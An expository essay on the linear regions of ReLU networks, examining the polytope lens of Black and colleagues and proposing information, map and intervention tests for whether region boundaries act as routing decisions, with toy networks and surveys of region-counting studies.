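Black and colleagues compared region boundaries with boundaries of meaning. They were responding to the difficulty of explaining networks neuron by neuron when some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore describe networks in terms of directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But a direction may not keep its meaning at every scale. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations from a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

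Their alternative, the polytope, is a region, though mostly one in a hidden layer's activation space, with boundaries set by the neurons from that layer onwards. They expect adjacent polytopes to have similar affine maps unless the neuron that turns on or off between them has unusually large weights. A unit of meaning would then be a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar maps. This differs from treating each boundary as a switch, because crossing a single boundary should change very little. A decision would require many boundaries close together, or a few with large effects.

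Black and colleagues gave two reasons why training might place boundaries between different meanings. First, a layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and one feature weakly activates neurons that serve another. A ReLU can block this interference if its threshold lies between the features. Second, a ReLU can fold the data so that later layers can separate classes that no flat surface could separate before. In the exclusive-or network, no straight line in the coordinates h1 and h2 separates the two answers, but g supplies a third coordinate that lets a plane separate them.

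They derived three predictions:

1. A direction with several meanings overlaps with several groups of polytopes that have one meaning each.
2. Boundaries are denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.
3. When one scales an activation vector, the network's answer tends to change where the vector crosses densely packed boundaries.

Black and colleagues concluded that their experiments supported the first two predictions and only partly supported the third.

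### Clusters of activations and patterns

To test the first prediction, they collected activations from InceptionV1 and from several MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, treating each token of text as a separate point. They grouped nearby points with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN and inspected the clusters. Most had a single recognisable meaning. Some clusters in InceptionV1 contained activations for one type of animal, and some in the later layers of GPT-2 Small contained activations for DNA strings or particular emotional states.

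This result does not require region boundaries. Black and colleagues reason that neural networks are approximately smooth functions, so any small enough area of activation space should have one meaning. The same reasoning applies to a network with smooth activation functions and no regions.

They then reduced each activation to a binary pattern and clustered the patterns by Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose on/off states differ. The clusters were again meaningful. In GPT-2 Small, one cluster from the early layers contained "http" and "https", and one from the later layers contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Another, from the last three layers, contained references to figures and tables in scientific documents.

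Black and colleagues point out that even if meaning survives when only the on/off states are kept, the states are not necessarily what carries it. Their reason is that the linear inequalities behind a pattern of states confine the activation to a small region, so much of the information about its magnitude survives. Similarly, recording only whether a point on a ruler lies above or below each of a hundred evenly spaced marks locates it to within about a hundredth of the ruler's length.

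The last three layers of GPT-2 Small contain 9,216 MLP neurons, so their pattern can locate an activation quite finely. Patterns may therefore group similar inputs because they record roughly where the inputs lie, whether or not any switch acts as a decision. Comparing the network's thresholds with equally many arbitrary ones would help to separate these explanations. If the network's thresholds grouped inputs by meaning much better, that would suggest that training had placed them at meaningful points.

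Another test went against the strongest version of the polytope lens, in which even carefully chosen directions change meaning across boundaries. Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 Small with non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents each activation as a sum of non-negative parts. They also clustered the binary patterns from the same layer and labelled the clusters by meaning. They then checked which clusters contained the activations most closely aligned with each direction, and found that the directions largely had one meaning each. They inferred that the affine maps of the different polytopes in this layer are similar to some extent. This is evidence against strong routing in that layer, but it is indirect because it relies on what the inputs mean and not on a comparison of the maps.

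Lee Sharkey, one of the study's two lead authors, explained in a comment on the Alignment Forum that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can also coexist. If every boundary passes through the origin, scaling a vector never changes its pattern, so each polytope is in effect a set of directions. Sharkey thought it reasonable that layer normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales activation vectors to a standard size, might favour meaningful directions, but he did not know how strongly.

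### Boundary density

To test the second prediction, Black and colleagues measured the boundary density, which is the Hamming distance between two patterns divided by the Euclidean distance between the corresponding activation vectors. The division is necessary because images of different classes tend to produce activations that lie further apart, and a longer path crosses more boundaries even at the same density.

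The Hamming distance can undercount the boundaries between two points, because a neuron may switch twice along the way. In the exclusive-or network, the inputs (2, −2) and (−2, 2) have the patterns 101 and 011, which differ in two places. The straight line between the inputs also crosses the boundary of g twice, but g is on at both ends, so these crossings do not add to the distance.

In the trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained version, region boundaries were less dense between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small, but chance is not a plausible explanation (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The difference also grew in layers closer to the output, which Black and colleagues expected because early layers detect lines and curves, and two pictures of dogs may have few of these in common.

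The untrained network controls for the mere presence of regions. However, Black and colleagues found in another experiment that the untrained network converged on the same output even when its inputs and early activations differed. If this also happened here, the neurons in its later layers could not have differed much between classes, and the control is weaker than it appears.

Dividing by Euclidean distance may not completely remove the influence of distance either. Suppose all boundaries pass through the origin at random orientations and all activation vectors have the same length. The expected number of neurons that differ between two vectors is then proportional to the angle between them, but the straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle. Pairs at 90 degrees would therefore have a density about 6% higher than pairs at 60 degrees, even though the boundaries are unrelated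 to class. Real networks do not meet these conditions exactly, but if training increases the angles between classes, this effect could account for part of a small difference and for its growth in later layers.

Even without these complications, the result concerns averages over a very large number of boundaries. A slightly higher density of region boundaries between classes is equally compatible with a few neurons acting as switches between the classes and with a continuous function that bends somewhat more where its output has to change.

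Black and colleagues also measured density along paths from the activation of one image to that of an image of another class, starting in an early layer called inception3a. They estimated the density at each step from 150 random points nearby. It was highest in the middle of the path, where the network's answer changed several times, but they call this trend relatively weak and the evidence tentative. When they averaged over 200 paths per layer, the density in early layers again rose near the middle, which they attributed to the path leaving the range of typical activations. In later layers the curve flattened. If boundaries were concentrated between classes, the density should peak near the middle in later layers too, especially since these layers had the largest density difference between classes.

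### Scaling an activation

Black and colleagues' third prediction is that multiplying a single activation vector by different factors will change the network's answer where the scaled vector crosses many boundaries, since the affine map changes most there. Scaling does change the answer in InceptionV1, although it could not in a purely linear network without biases, where multiplying a hidden activation by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number.

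Black and colleagues scaled activations in inception3a and plotted the density of boundaries alongside the class scores. The density peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin, as if a shell of closely packed boundaries surrounded the origin. The peak also appeared when they replaced the activation with random noise, so it does not depend on the vector representing anything meaningful. The peak was absent in the untrained network. When they scaled the activations up, the vectors crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the network's answer still changed many times. They concluded that dense boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

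The form of the decision boundary explains how answers can change where region boundaries are sparse. If a scaled activation t·v stays within one region, the score of class i is t(a_i·v) + c_i, a straight line in t. The lines of two classes with different slopes can cross without any neuron switching. Black and colleagues similarly suggest that a large activation can move a long way even when the transformations it undergoes are small. In this part of the experiment, the size of the activation was enough to change the answer, with little or no change in which neurons were active.

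## What it would take for a region boundary to be a routing decision

"Routing" has a weak and a strong sense for ReLU networks. In the weak sense, it means that the gates determine which weights act on an input. In the strong sense, it means that a few groups of activation patterns carry information about the task and apply clearly different maps, and that altering them changes the output as predicted. Weak routing follows from the arithmetic of any ReLU network, but whether strong routing occurs depends on the particular network and the data it receives.

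### The sum over paths

The sum over paths that gives a region's matrix A also gives the output itself. In a network with two hidden layers, the path from the input coordinate x_i through the neurons j and k contributes

x_i · w_ij · g_j · w_jk · g_k · w_k,

where the w's are the weights of the three connections and g_j and g_k are the gates of the two neurons. A bias starts a shorter path at its own neuron. The output is the sum of all these contributions plus the output's own bias. Each further layer adds one more weight and one more gate to every path.

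The exclusive-or network f = h1 + h2 − 2g has four paths from its inputs to its output. Each input reaches f once directly from its first-layer neuron, with weight 1, and once through g, with weight −2. The bias of g, −1, starts a fifth path that contributes (−1)·(−2) = 2. At (0.9, 0.9) all the gates are 1, and the paths add up to 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 2 = 0.2. At (0.45, 0.45) the gate of g is 0, which closes the three paths through g, and the two direct paths add up to 0.9.

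A closed gate blocks every path through its neuron. If half the neurons in each of three hidden layers are on, only one path in eight is open. So it is accurate to say that different inputs take different paths through a ReLU network. But the formula holds for any weights, including random ones, so it is not evidence that training has organised the paths.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, raised the objection about random weights in the forum discussion of the polytope lens. He therefore took the substantive claim to be that polytopes are a more natural way to interpret what a network does. He also denied that the rival approach, which explains networks through directions, assumes that networks are linear. In his view, nonlinearities turn the meaningful directions of one layer into new meaningful directions in the next, and the task is to find out how.

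Sharkey had argued earlier that the polytope lens is relevant only to what a perfectly linear model cannot explain. That answers a different question, since a random ReLU network is also nonlinear. Another commenter asked how polytopes could help extract a feature shared by many photographs and combine it with another picture. Sharkey called this a major research question that needs an answer before polytopes can be really useful for explaining mechanisms, so neither side treated the geometry as sufficient.

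### Three tests

A claim of strong routing should pass three tests:

1. The information test: the activation pattern, or the part of it that the claim is about, is informative about the task. It might indicate the correct answer, for example, or the kind of processing an input needs.
2. The map test: the patterns that occur on real data fall into a few groups, with similar affine maps within each group and clearly different maps between groups.
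3. The intervention test: giving an input the pattern of another group, without changing the input itself, changes the output in the way the claim predicts.

The information test is easy to pass by accident, because even arbitrary thresholds show roughly where an input lies. A fair test therefore compares the trained network's pattern with one from an untrained network or from the same number of arbitrary thresholds.

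The map test needs a measure of how much two maps differ. When a commenter asked how to measure this for neighbouring polytopes, Sharkey said he was not sure but suggested the Frobenius norm of the difference between their matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. He added that this difference has no upper limit, because the neuron that switches could have arbitrarily large weights. The norm of the difference is easier to interpret when compared with the norms of the maps themselves. When g switches on in the exclusive-or network, the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). This is a large change, because the difference has a norm of about 2.8, twice that of either gradient.

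The comparison should also cover only inputs like those in the data. Two matrices can differ greatly in their effect on a direction in which the data never vary, but that difference would not affect the network's behaviour on such inputs.

The intervention test is needed because a pattern can accompany a computation without causing it. A commenter in the polytope discussion in effect described such a test, which would find the neurons whose on/off states are shared across sunny photographs, then set those neurons to the same states while the network processes a photograph of a duck. If the states carry the feature, the network should process the photograph as if the duck were in the sun. Sharkey considered a related idea, adding and subtracting directions in the space of activation patterns, but strongly expected the directions to interact, so that simple addition would not always work. The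 rank-one formula gives one reason to expect this, since a neuron's effect on the output depends on which later neurons are on.

In this test, unlike in an ablation, the neurons take the states they would have had for another kind of input.

### A boundary with the same function on both sides

Two neurons can compute the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

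For positive x, only the neuron ReLU(x) is on, and for negative x, only ReLU(−x) is. The boundary at 0 separates two activation patterns, but the network outputs x on both sides of it.

If the task is to tell positive numbers from negative ones, the pattern passes the information test perfectly. It fails the map test because the two maps are identical. It also fails the intervention test, because swapping the two gates leaves the output unchanged. When x is 2, for example, the swap makes the neuron ReLU(x) contribute nothing, and the other neuron passes on its pre-activation of −2, which its output weight of −1 turns into 2.

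Ablation would be misleading in this network. Zeroing the neuron ReLU(x) changes the output at x = 2 from 2 to 0, which is a large effect, even though the network doesn't have two different computations to route between. A large loss after ablation is therefore evidence that a neuron contributes to the output, but not that it routes between computations.

### Many boundaries along a curve

A network can approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1 by joining the curve's values at n + 1 evenly spaced points with straight lines:

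f(x) = (1/n)·ReLU(x) + (2/n)·[ReLU(x − 1/n) + ReLU(x − 2/n) + … + ReLU(x − (n−1)/n)].

The slope is 1/n on the first piece and rises by 2/n at each boundary. With n = 10, the slopes are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. The approximation is never off by more than 1/(4n²), which is 0.0025 here.

The pattern is very informative about x² because it locates x to within a tenth, but almost any nine thresholds spread over the interval would also be informative. The network fails the map test because its ten slopes are evenly spaced, which leaves no natural way to group them. Changing a single gate also has little effect. At x = 0.55, forcing on the neuron that normally switches at 0.6 lowers the output from 0.305 to 0.295.

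Adding neurons is another way to recognise this case. With n = 100, each boundary changes the slope by only 0.02, and this change shrinks as the network grows. If a boundary separated two different computations, the difference between them would not shrink just because the network had more neurons. One participant in the polytope discussion compared this use of regions to the mesh of a video game character, which has the most polygons in the face because the face needs the most detail.

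Some trained networks also seem to use ReLU in this way. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* analyses a small network with one MLP layer that learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). It interprets the layer as performing quadrature, which estimates an integral from a function's values at a limited number of points, and presents this as overturning the idea that neurons are merely on/off switches. *An Interactive Introduction to Grokking and Mechanistic Interpretability* reaches a compatible conclusion about a small network for the same task, in which ReLU takes the place of squaring in an exact solution and introduces only a small error.

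A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles. Let θ be half the sum of the two angles, and let a neuron receive cos(θ + φ), up to a scale factor, where φ is the neuron's own phase. Squaring this gives 1/2 + (1/2)·cos(2θ + 2φ), where 2θ is the sum the task requires. Applying ReLU instead gives about 0.21·cos(2θ + 2φ) plus other terms, which largely cancel when the network adds up many neurons with evenly spaced phases and suitable output weights.

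Every neuron in this scheme switches on and off, but a different set of evenly spaced phases would put the switches elsewhere and work equally well. A squaring function, which has no switch, would give an exact result. This favours the continuous reading for modular addition. However, the task has an unusually regular structure, and *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* describes its evidence as partly anecdotal.

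### A network that selects one of two inputs

A different network with two neurons does route in the strong sense:

ReLU(a + s − 1) + ReLU(b − s).

The inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, and s is a selector. When s is 1, the first neuron outputs a and the second outputs 0, because b − 1 is never positive. When s is 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs b. The network therefore returns a or b depending on the selector.

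If s only takes the values 0 and 1, the network passes the information test, since the pattern identifies which input the network should return, except when that input is exactly 0, because both neurons are then off. The network also passes the map test, because its two patterns have the maps a + s − 1 and b − s, and neither map depends on the input that the other returns.

The intervention test needs more care. Take a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and s = 1, for which the output is 0.8. Swapping the gates produces −0.4 rather than b, because the other region's map is b − s and s is still 1. Setting s to 0 would give 0.6, but that changes the input as well as the pattern.

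The prediction should be about which inputs affect the output. After the swap, raising b by 0.1 should raise the output by 0.1, and changing a should have no effect. Both are true, so the network passes. In a large network, forcing neurons into the states of another group may also produce an output that no ordinary input produces, because it combines one input's signals with another input's gates. Anyone making a routing claim should therefore specify the expected change before the experiment, and failing to reproduce the other group's usual answer does not refute the claim.

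The selection also depends on the range of a and b. If b could be 1.5, the second neuron would output 0.5 even when s is 1, and part of b would end up in the answer. The selector removes the unwanted value by pushing it to zero or below, so it has to subtract at least the largest value that can occur.

### The same network with an intermediate selector

The weights of this network do not force s to be 0 or 1. The following table shows what happens between these values when a is 0.8 and b is 0.6.

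| Selector s | Pre-activations | Pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and −0.4 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 and −0.3 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 11 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 and 0.5 | 01 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.2 and 0.6 | 01 | 0.6 |

At s = 0.5, the gates no longer depend only on the selector. The first neuron is on whenever a exceeds 0.5, and the second whenever b does. When both are on, the output is a + b − 1, which is smaller than either input. If a and b are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, all four on/off patterns are equally common, and they indicate the sizes of a and b rather than which one to return.

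The network still routes approximately when s is slightly off 0 or 1. When s is 0.95, the output is always within 0.05 of a, and the pattern is 10 for about 90% of such inputs. The same weights therefore route if s stays near 0 or 1 on the data, and blend the inputs if s is often in the middle. To decide whether a network routes in the strong sense, we have to examine its inputs as well as its weights.

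### Explicit routers and the continuity objection

Some language models have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain a router by design. Each layer has several sub-networks, called experts, and the router scores each expert for each token. A top-k router runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted according to the scores. The layer's output can jump where two experts tie for the last of the k places. Suppose k is 1, both experts have a weight of one half at the tie, and they output 3 and −3. An arbitrarily small change in the token's vector can then change the layer's output from 1.5 to −1.5.

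A ReLU network's output cannot jump at a region boundary. A neuron's gate multiplies the same number that determines whether the gate is open, and that number is zero when the gate switches, so the neuron contributes nothing at that point. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router's score and the expert's output are separate numbers, so an expert's output can be large when its score ties with another's.

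Sharkey mentioned another scheme with explicit selection, in which a system stores a separate linear map for each of N reference points and applies the map for the point nearest the input. These maps can be arbitrary, but the system has to store and look up N matrices. A ReLU network generates all its maps from one shared set of weights, so it needs less storage, but neighbouring maps can differ only by the contribution of the neuron that switches.

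An explicit router does not guarantee strong routing. If training leaves two experts with nearly the same weights, the choice between them is discrete but makes almost no difference, and the layer fails the map test.

The continuity objection is that a ReLU network makes no decisions at its region boundaries, since its output is the same on both sides of a boundary. If a decision has to be a jump, this is correct. However, a continuous function can be so steep that it acts as a switch on nearly all inputs. For example, a network can compute the selector s from another quantity t with two neurons:

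s = ReLU(100t + 0.5) − ReLU(100t − 0.5).

This function is 0 when t is below −0.005 and 1 when t is above 0.005, and it rises in a straight line in between. If t is spread evenly between −1 and 1, only 0.5% of inputs give the selector s an intermediate value. For the rest, s is exactly 0 or 1, and the network returns exactly a or b.

A single region boundary can change only the slope of a function. This step needs two boundaries, one where the ramp begins and one where it ends, and the choice happens between them. A search for decisions in a trained network therefore has to look for sets of boundaries that together produce a step, because testing neurons one at a time could miss these decisions.

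The objection still partly applies to inputs on the ramp. If the possible values of t form an unbroken range that includes both sides of the ramp, some inputs must give a mixture. These inputs may be rare, but they are often the ambiguous ones on which a decision matters most. The inputs of a language model do not form an unbroken range, because text consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary. There may be no text for which t falls on the ramp, but this depends on the network and would have to be measured.

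Because of layer normalisation, making a vector in a transformer longer has almost no effect on which neurons of an MLP layer are on, but turning it can change them. In the discussion below the forum post *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, its author proposed rotating a normalised vector towards another direction and measuring how smoothly the layer's output changes. Smooth changes would suggest that one can explain the layer without reference to its regions.

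Since the output never jumps, "smoothly" has to refer to how evenly the change is spread along the path. One measure is the share of the total change that occurs in the steepest hundredth of the path. This share is about 2% for x² between 0 and 1, and 100% for the steep selector as t moves from −1 to 1. A high share would suggest a switch but would not identify its role, so the three tests would still be necessary.

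### Networks as decision trees

A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes/no tests until the input reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows that every ReLU network has an equivalent tree, one that gives exactly the same output for every input. The tree tests, layer by layer, whether each neuron is on, and each leaf holds the affine map for one activation pattern.

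For the exclusive-or network, the tree has three levels of questions and eight possible leaves, one of which is empty. The number of possible leaves doubles with each additional neuron, so a network with 64 hidden neurons has up to 2^64 leaves, or about 18 billion billion. Many of them are usually empty, but a tree that lists only the nonempty ones can still be far larger than the network.

An ordinary decision tree tests one variable at a time, for instance whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees. The trees here, like those of Monke and colleagues, test a weighted combination of inputs at each split, so each split is a hyperplane at some angle to the axes. Each leaf contains an affine function, so reaching a leaf does not by itself determine a classifier's answer.

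Aytekin's equivalence is correct, but it establishes only weak routing. It holds for random networks as well as trained ones, and it turns the two-neuron identity function into a tree whose two non-empty leaves both contain the function x. A tree is evidence of strong routing only if its leaves fall into a few groups that pass the three tests.

Conversely, a tree cannot always be converted exactly into a ReLU network, because an ordinary tree's output jumps at each split and a ReLU network can only approximate a jump. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) works out what this approximation requires of networks with one hidden layer, as measured by Radon total variation. For a function of one variable, this is essentially the total amount by which the slope changes. For several variables, it corresponds to the smallest total size of weights with which an infinitely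 wide network of this kind can represent the function.

The measure is much larger for a sharp switch than for a smooth curve. On the interval from 0 to 1, the slope of the piecewise approximation to x² changes by a total of 2(n − 1)/n, which stays below 2 however many boundaries there are. A ramp from 0 to 1 over a width of ε has a slope of 1/ε, so its slope changes by a total of 2/ε, half where the ramp starts and half where it ends. For the steep selector above, which has a width of 0.01, the total is 200. As the ramp narrows to a step, the total grows without limit.

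Kumar proves that a tree that outputs 1 inside an axis-aligned box and 0 outside it has infinite cost in any number of dimensions. With more than one input variable, replacing each split with a ramp still leaves the cost infinite when the splits face in different directions. Blurring the whole tree with a Gaussian makes the cost finite, but Kumar's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

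The result is different if only the final yes/no answer has to match. Kumar constructs a smooth score with a finite cost that is at least 1 inside the box and below 1 everywhere else. Thresholding this score at 1 reproduces the tree's answers exactly, although the score does not jump at the edge of the box. The score can also come close to the tree's own 0 and 1 on average, as long as little of the data lies in a thin layer around the box's surface. The same kind of condition lets the steep selector act as a switch.

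Kumar also trained networks with one hidden layer to recognise a box in ten dimensions. At a given accuracy, networks with more neurons had higher measured complexity. Kumar measured complexity as half the sum of the squared weights, which can exceed the complexity of the function itself, so the increase may partly reflect the larger number of weights.

These theorems cover only one hidden layer and weights of limited total size. A second hidden layer removes part of the difficulty. If r1 and r2 are ramps from 0 to 1 in two different variables, the neuron ReLU(r1 + r2 − 1) outputs 1 when both ramps are at 1 and 0 when either is at 0. Five neurons are therefore enough for a continuous version of a tree with two splits. The ramps still need large weights to be steep, so deeper networks built this way also need large weights for sharp selection.

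Kumar's thresholding result matters most for evidence about routing, because many different scores give the same answers after thresholding. A classifier can agree with a decision tree on every input even though its score changes gradually. Such agreement is therefore not evidence that the network follows the tree's branches internally. Finding out whether it does requires examining the network's patterns and maps.

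## How many regions there are and how much their computations differ

Most research on regions has counted them rather than compared their affine maps, and the map test requires that comparison. The counts still show how many maps there are to compare. A person could compare a dozen by hand, but if a network has millions of regions, anyone who claims that it routes has to show that most of the maps are close variants of a few.

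### Folding the input

The number of regions can grow very quickly with depth. Montúfar, Pascanu, Cho and Bengio showed this in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), with a construction in which each layer folds its input space. A fold maps different inputs to the same point, so every later layer computes the same output for them, and any boundary a later layer adds appears once in each folded part.

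The simplest case has one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons per layer:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1, so x and 1 − x give the same output. A second copy of T folds the interval again, so T(T(x)) has two peaks and four straight pieces. A third copy makes eight pieces. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, whereas 20 neurons in a single layer produce at most 21. With d inputs, a layer of 2d neurons can fold each coordinate separately and multiply the number of regions by 2^d.

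The computations in these regions vary less than one might expect from the number of regions. In the ten-layer network, every piece has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024, and pieces with the same slope differ only in their constants.

The construction also needs carefully chosen weights. If the first layer outputs 0.4·T(x) instead of T(x), its output never reaches 1/2, so the second neuron of the next layer never switches on and that layer adds no pieces.

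In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare what networks can represent with what they learn. They first prove that a straight line through the input space of a ReLU network crosses at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)⋯(n_L + 1) linear pieces, where the n's are the widths of the hidden layers. Within one piece, a neuron's pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the line, so it can cross zero only once, and a layer of n neurons cuts each piece into at most n + 1.

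They then trained networks with three hidden layers to fit curves with a known number of straight pieces, and counted a fit as successful if the error never exceeded 0.02. By their limit, a curve with 16 pieces needs at least 5 neurons, but the smallest network that learned one had 144 neurons. No network learned a curve with 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 neurons. The error threshold is strict, but the gap between 5 and 144 is so large that training evidently did not produce anything like repeated folding.

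### Typical networks

Hanin and Rolnick explain why such networks are rare. They consider networks with random weights and biases, N neurons, d inputs and no shared weights, and prove that the expected number of regions in a large enough cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(C·N)^d / d! if N is at least d.

The constant C depends on two quantities, neither of which can be too large: the average size of the gradient of each neuron's pre-activation, and how concentrated the distribution of the biases is around particular values when all the weights are known. The weights and biases must also have continuous distributions. Depth does not appear in the bound, but very deep and narrow networks can have larger gradients and therefore a larger C.

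In a network with one input, a neuron can add many boundaries in a short stretch only if its pre-activation swings widely, which requires large gradients, or makes many small swings around a level that its bias matches almost exactly. The conditions make both unlikely. The folding network adds many boundaries by using slopes that double at every layer.

For a network with N neurons and d inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's rule of thumb for the total number of regions is N^d/d!, roughly the number for a single layer of N neurons. For 96 neurons and two inputs, this gives 4,608.

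Training can violate the two conditions, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions during training. In networks learning to classify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, fell slightly, and recovered over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They also trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The count rose when the network had more to memorise, but only to a small multiple of its initial value. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made little difference.

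These counts are low relative to the exponential maximum, and they were made on lines and planes in input space. If a network has fewer neurons than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2^N per unit of volume, where N is the number of neurons. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so for a network with 96 neurons the bound is 2^96, or about 8 × 10²⁸, which is the number of all conceivable patterns. The theorem therefore does not show that a network with high-dimensional inputs has only a few patterns.

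### Harder tasks

Qi and colleagues tested whether a network uses more regions when its task is more complicated. They trained a network of three layers of 32 neurons on random points in a square with random labels, varied the number of points, and listed every region that intersected the square. Before training there were about 1,150 regions. The table gives averages over five runs after 10,000 epochs.

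| Training points | Regions in the square |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 |
| 500 | 3,929 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 68 |

With 10,000 points, the network failed to form a useful decision boundary, and most of its regions disappeared from the square. Hanin and Rolnick had also found that having more to memorise stopped increasing the number of regions once the task was so hard that training failed.

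The extra weight updates in an epoch with more points do not explain the collapse in the number of regions. Qi and colleagues counted 2,436 regions after 50,000 epochs on 200 points and 44 after 1,000 epochs on 10,000 points, although with 32 points per update both amount to between 300,000 and 350,000 updates. The training algorithm does affect the count. With 5,000 points, plain gradient descent left 962 regions, compared with 452 under the standard setting. The drop was milder in three dimensions. A network of the same size started with about 12,660 regions in a cube and had 12,209 after 100 epochs on 10,000 points, but 6,163 after 100 epochs on 100,000 points.

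Random labels have no structure to learn, and this network was too small to memorise so many of them. The experiment therefore shows that region counts depend on whether training succeeds. It does not support either reading of the regions, because a network that fails to fit its data needs neither switches nor a finely bent curve.

### How regions connect

In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) treat the regions as nodes of a graph, with an edge between any two that share a face. Following an edge switches one neuron on or off. They prove that for almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. The seven regions of the exclusive-or network f = h1 + h2 − 2g share nine faces, so they average 18/7, or about 2.6, neighbours, below the limit of 4 for two inputs.

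They also bound the diameter of the graph, which is the largest number of faces that a shortest route between two regions crosses. The diameter is at most (m + 1)^ℓ for a network with ℓ layers of at most m neurons each. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' limit for straight lines, since a straight line is a possible route.

Gaines and Bi then trained small networks to separate three clusters of points and listed all their regions. With five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, the networks had about 5 million regions on average, with 9.8 neighbours each. The estimated diameter was 71, far below the theoretical limit of 83,521. Networks with a single layer of 16 neurons had about 6,900 regions, 9.0 neighbours per region and a diameter of 23.

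The number of neighbours matters for the intervention test. From a typical region of the largest network, only about 10 of the 64 neurons can be switched by crossing a single boundary. Flipping the gate of any other neuron produces a pattern that no adjacent region has, and perhaps one that no input produces. Flipping gates at random will therefore mostly create combinations that did not occur in training.

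In networks trained on MNIST, small CIFAR-10 photographs and Californian house prices, regions that contained training data had more neighbours than average. Gaines and Bi do not establish why. Part of the difference may be a sampling effect that requires no learning. A data point is more likely to fall in a large region, and large regions tend to have more faces and so more neighbours. For example, when straight lines cut a plane at random, the average cell has 4 sides, but the cell around a fixed point averages about 4.9.

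### What a count leaves out

The number of linear regions in a network depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues identify six definitions in the literature and give a network of six neurons that has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on which is used. They also prove that exact counting is intractable under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide even whether a network has more than one linear region, that is, whether its activation patterns differ in their effect at all. These are worst-case results, so it is still possible to compare the regions' maps at a sample of real inputs.

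A bigger problem is that a count gives every boundary the same weight. The computations in neighbouring regions differ by one rank-one term, which may be tiny. Adding a thousand neurons with output weights of a billionth can create thousands of regions without noticeably changing the network's output. The steep selector from the previous section, however, has only two boundaries and switches the network from one input to the other. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a related objection by Gamba and co-authors (2022), who argue that the density of regions can misrepresent how nonlinear a large network effectively is.

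Distant regions can differ a lot even when neighbouring regions differ little. In the ten-piece approximation to x², the last slope is 19 times the first. A useful test would be to compare the maps at many pairs of real inputs. The maps would form groups if most differences were either small or large, with few in between, and would look like samples from one curve if the differences were spread evenly over the whole range.

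Many regions also contain no data. For house prices and CIFAR-10, Gaines and Bi stopped their search after 8 million regions, then found which regions 10,000 training points were in. Those points could occupy at most one in 800 of the 8 million regions. An empty region can have an unusual map without affecting any prediction on the data. A region with a single data point is poor evidence of a rule, since a rule should cover several cases.

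### One explanation for each region

*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses each region's map to explain the network's predictions. Its method, ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), finds which neurons are on for an input and calculates how much each input feature contributes to the output within that region. The paper reports that Re3 reproduced individual predictions without error on several tabular and image benchmark datasets.

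Re3's explanations match the network exactly because any ReLU network, trained or not, computes an affine function within each region. Re3 does not merge regions, so it produces as many explanations as there are regions containing data. It can explain a single prediction, but it cannot show whether the explanations of different predictions fall into groups.

Its explanations can also exaggerate the significance of a boundary. Suppose a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its value. In the exclusive-or network, the output at (0.49, 0.49) is 0.98, the sum of two contributions of 0.49. At (0.51, 0.51) the output is also 0.98, but it is the sum of a constant of 2 and two contributions of −0.51. The slope reverses between these points, so the second explanation correctly describes the effect of further changes. But a reader who saw only the contributions might conclude that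 the network had reached the same answer for opposite reasons, even though the inputs are almost identical and the output barely changes between them.

### Merging regions into regimes

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) try to replace the many regions with a few. They train a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a trained teacher network. They record which of the student's neurons are on for each training example, cluster these patterns into a chosen number of groups called regimes, and fit a linear model in each. For a new input, the prediction is a weighted average of the linear models, with nearly all the weight usually on one or a few of them.

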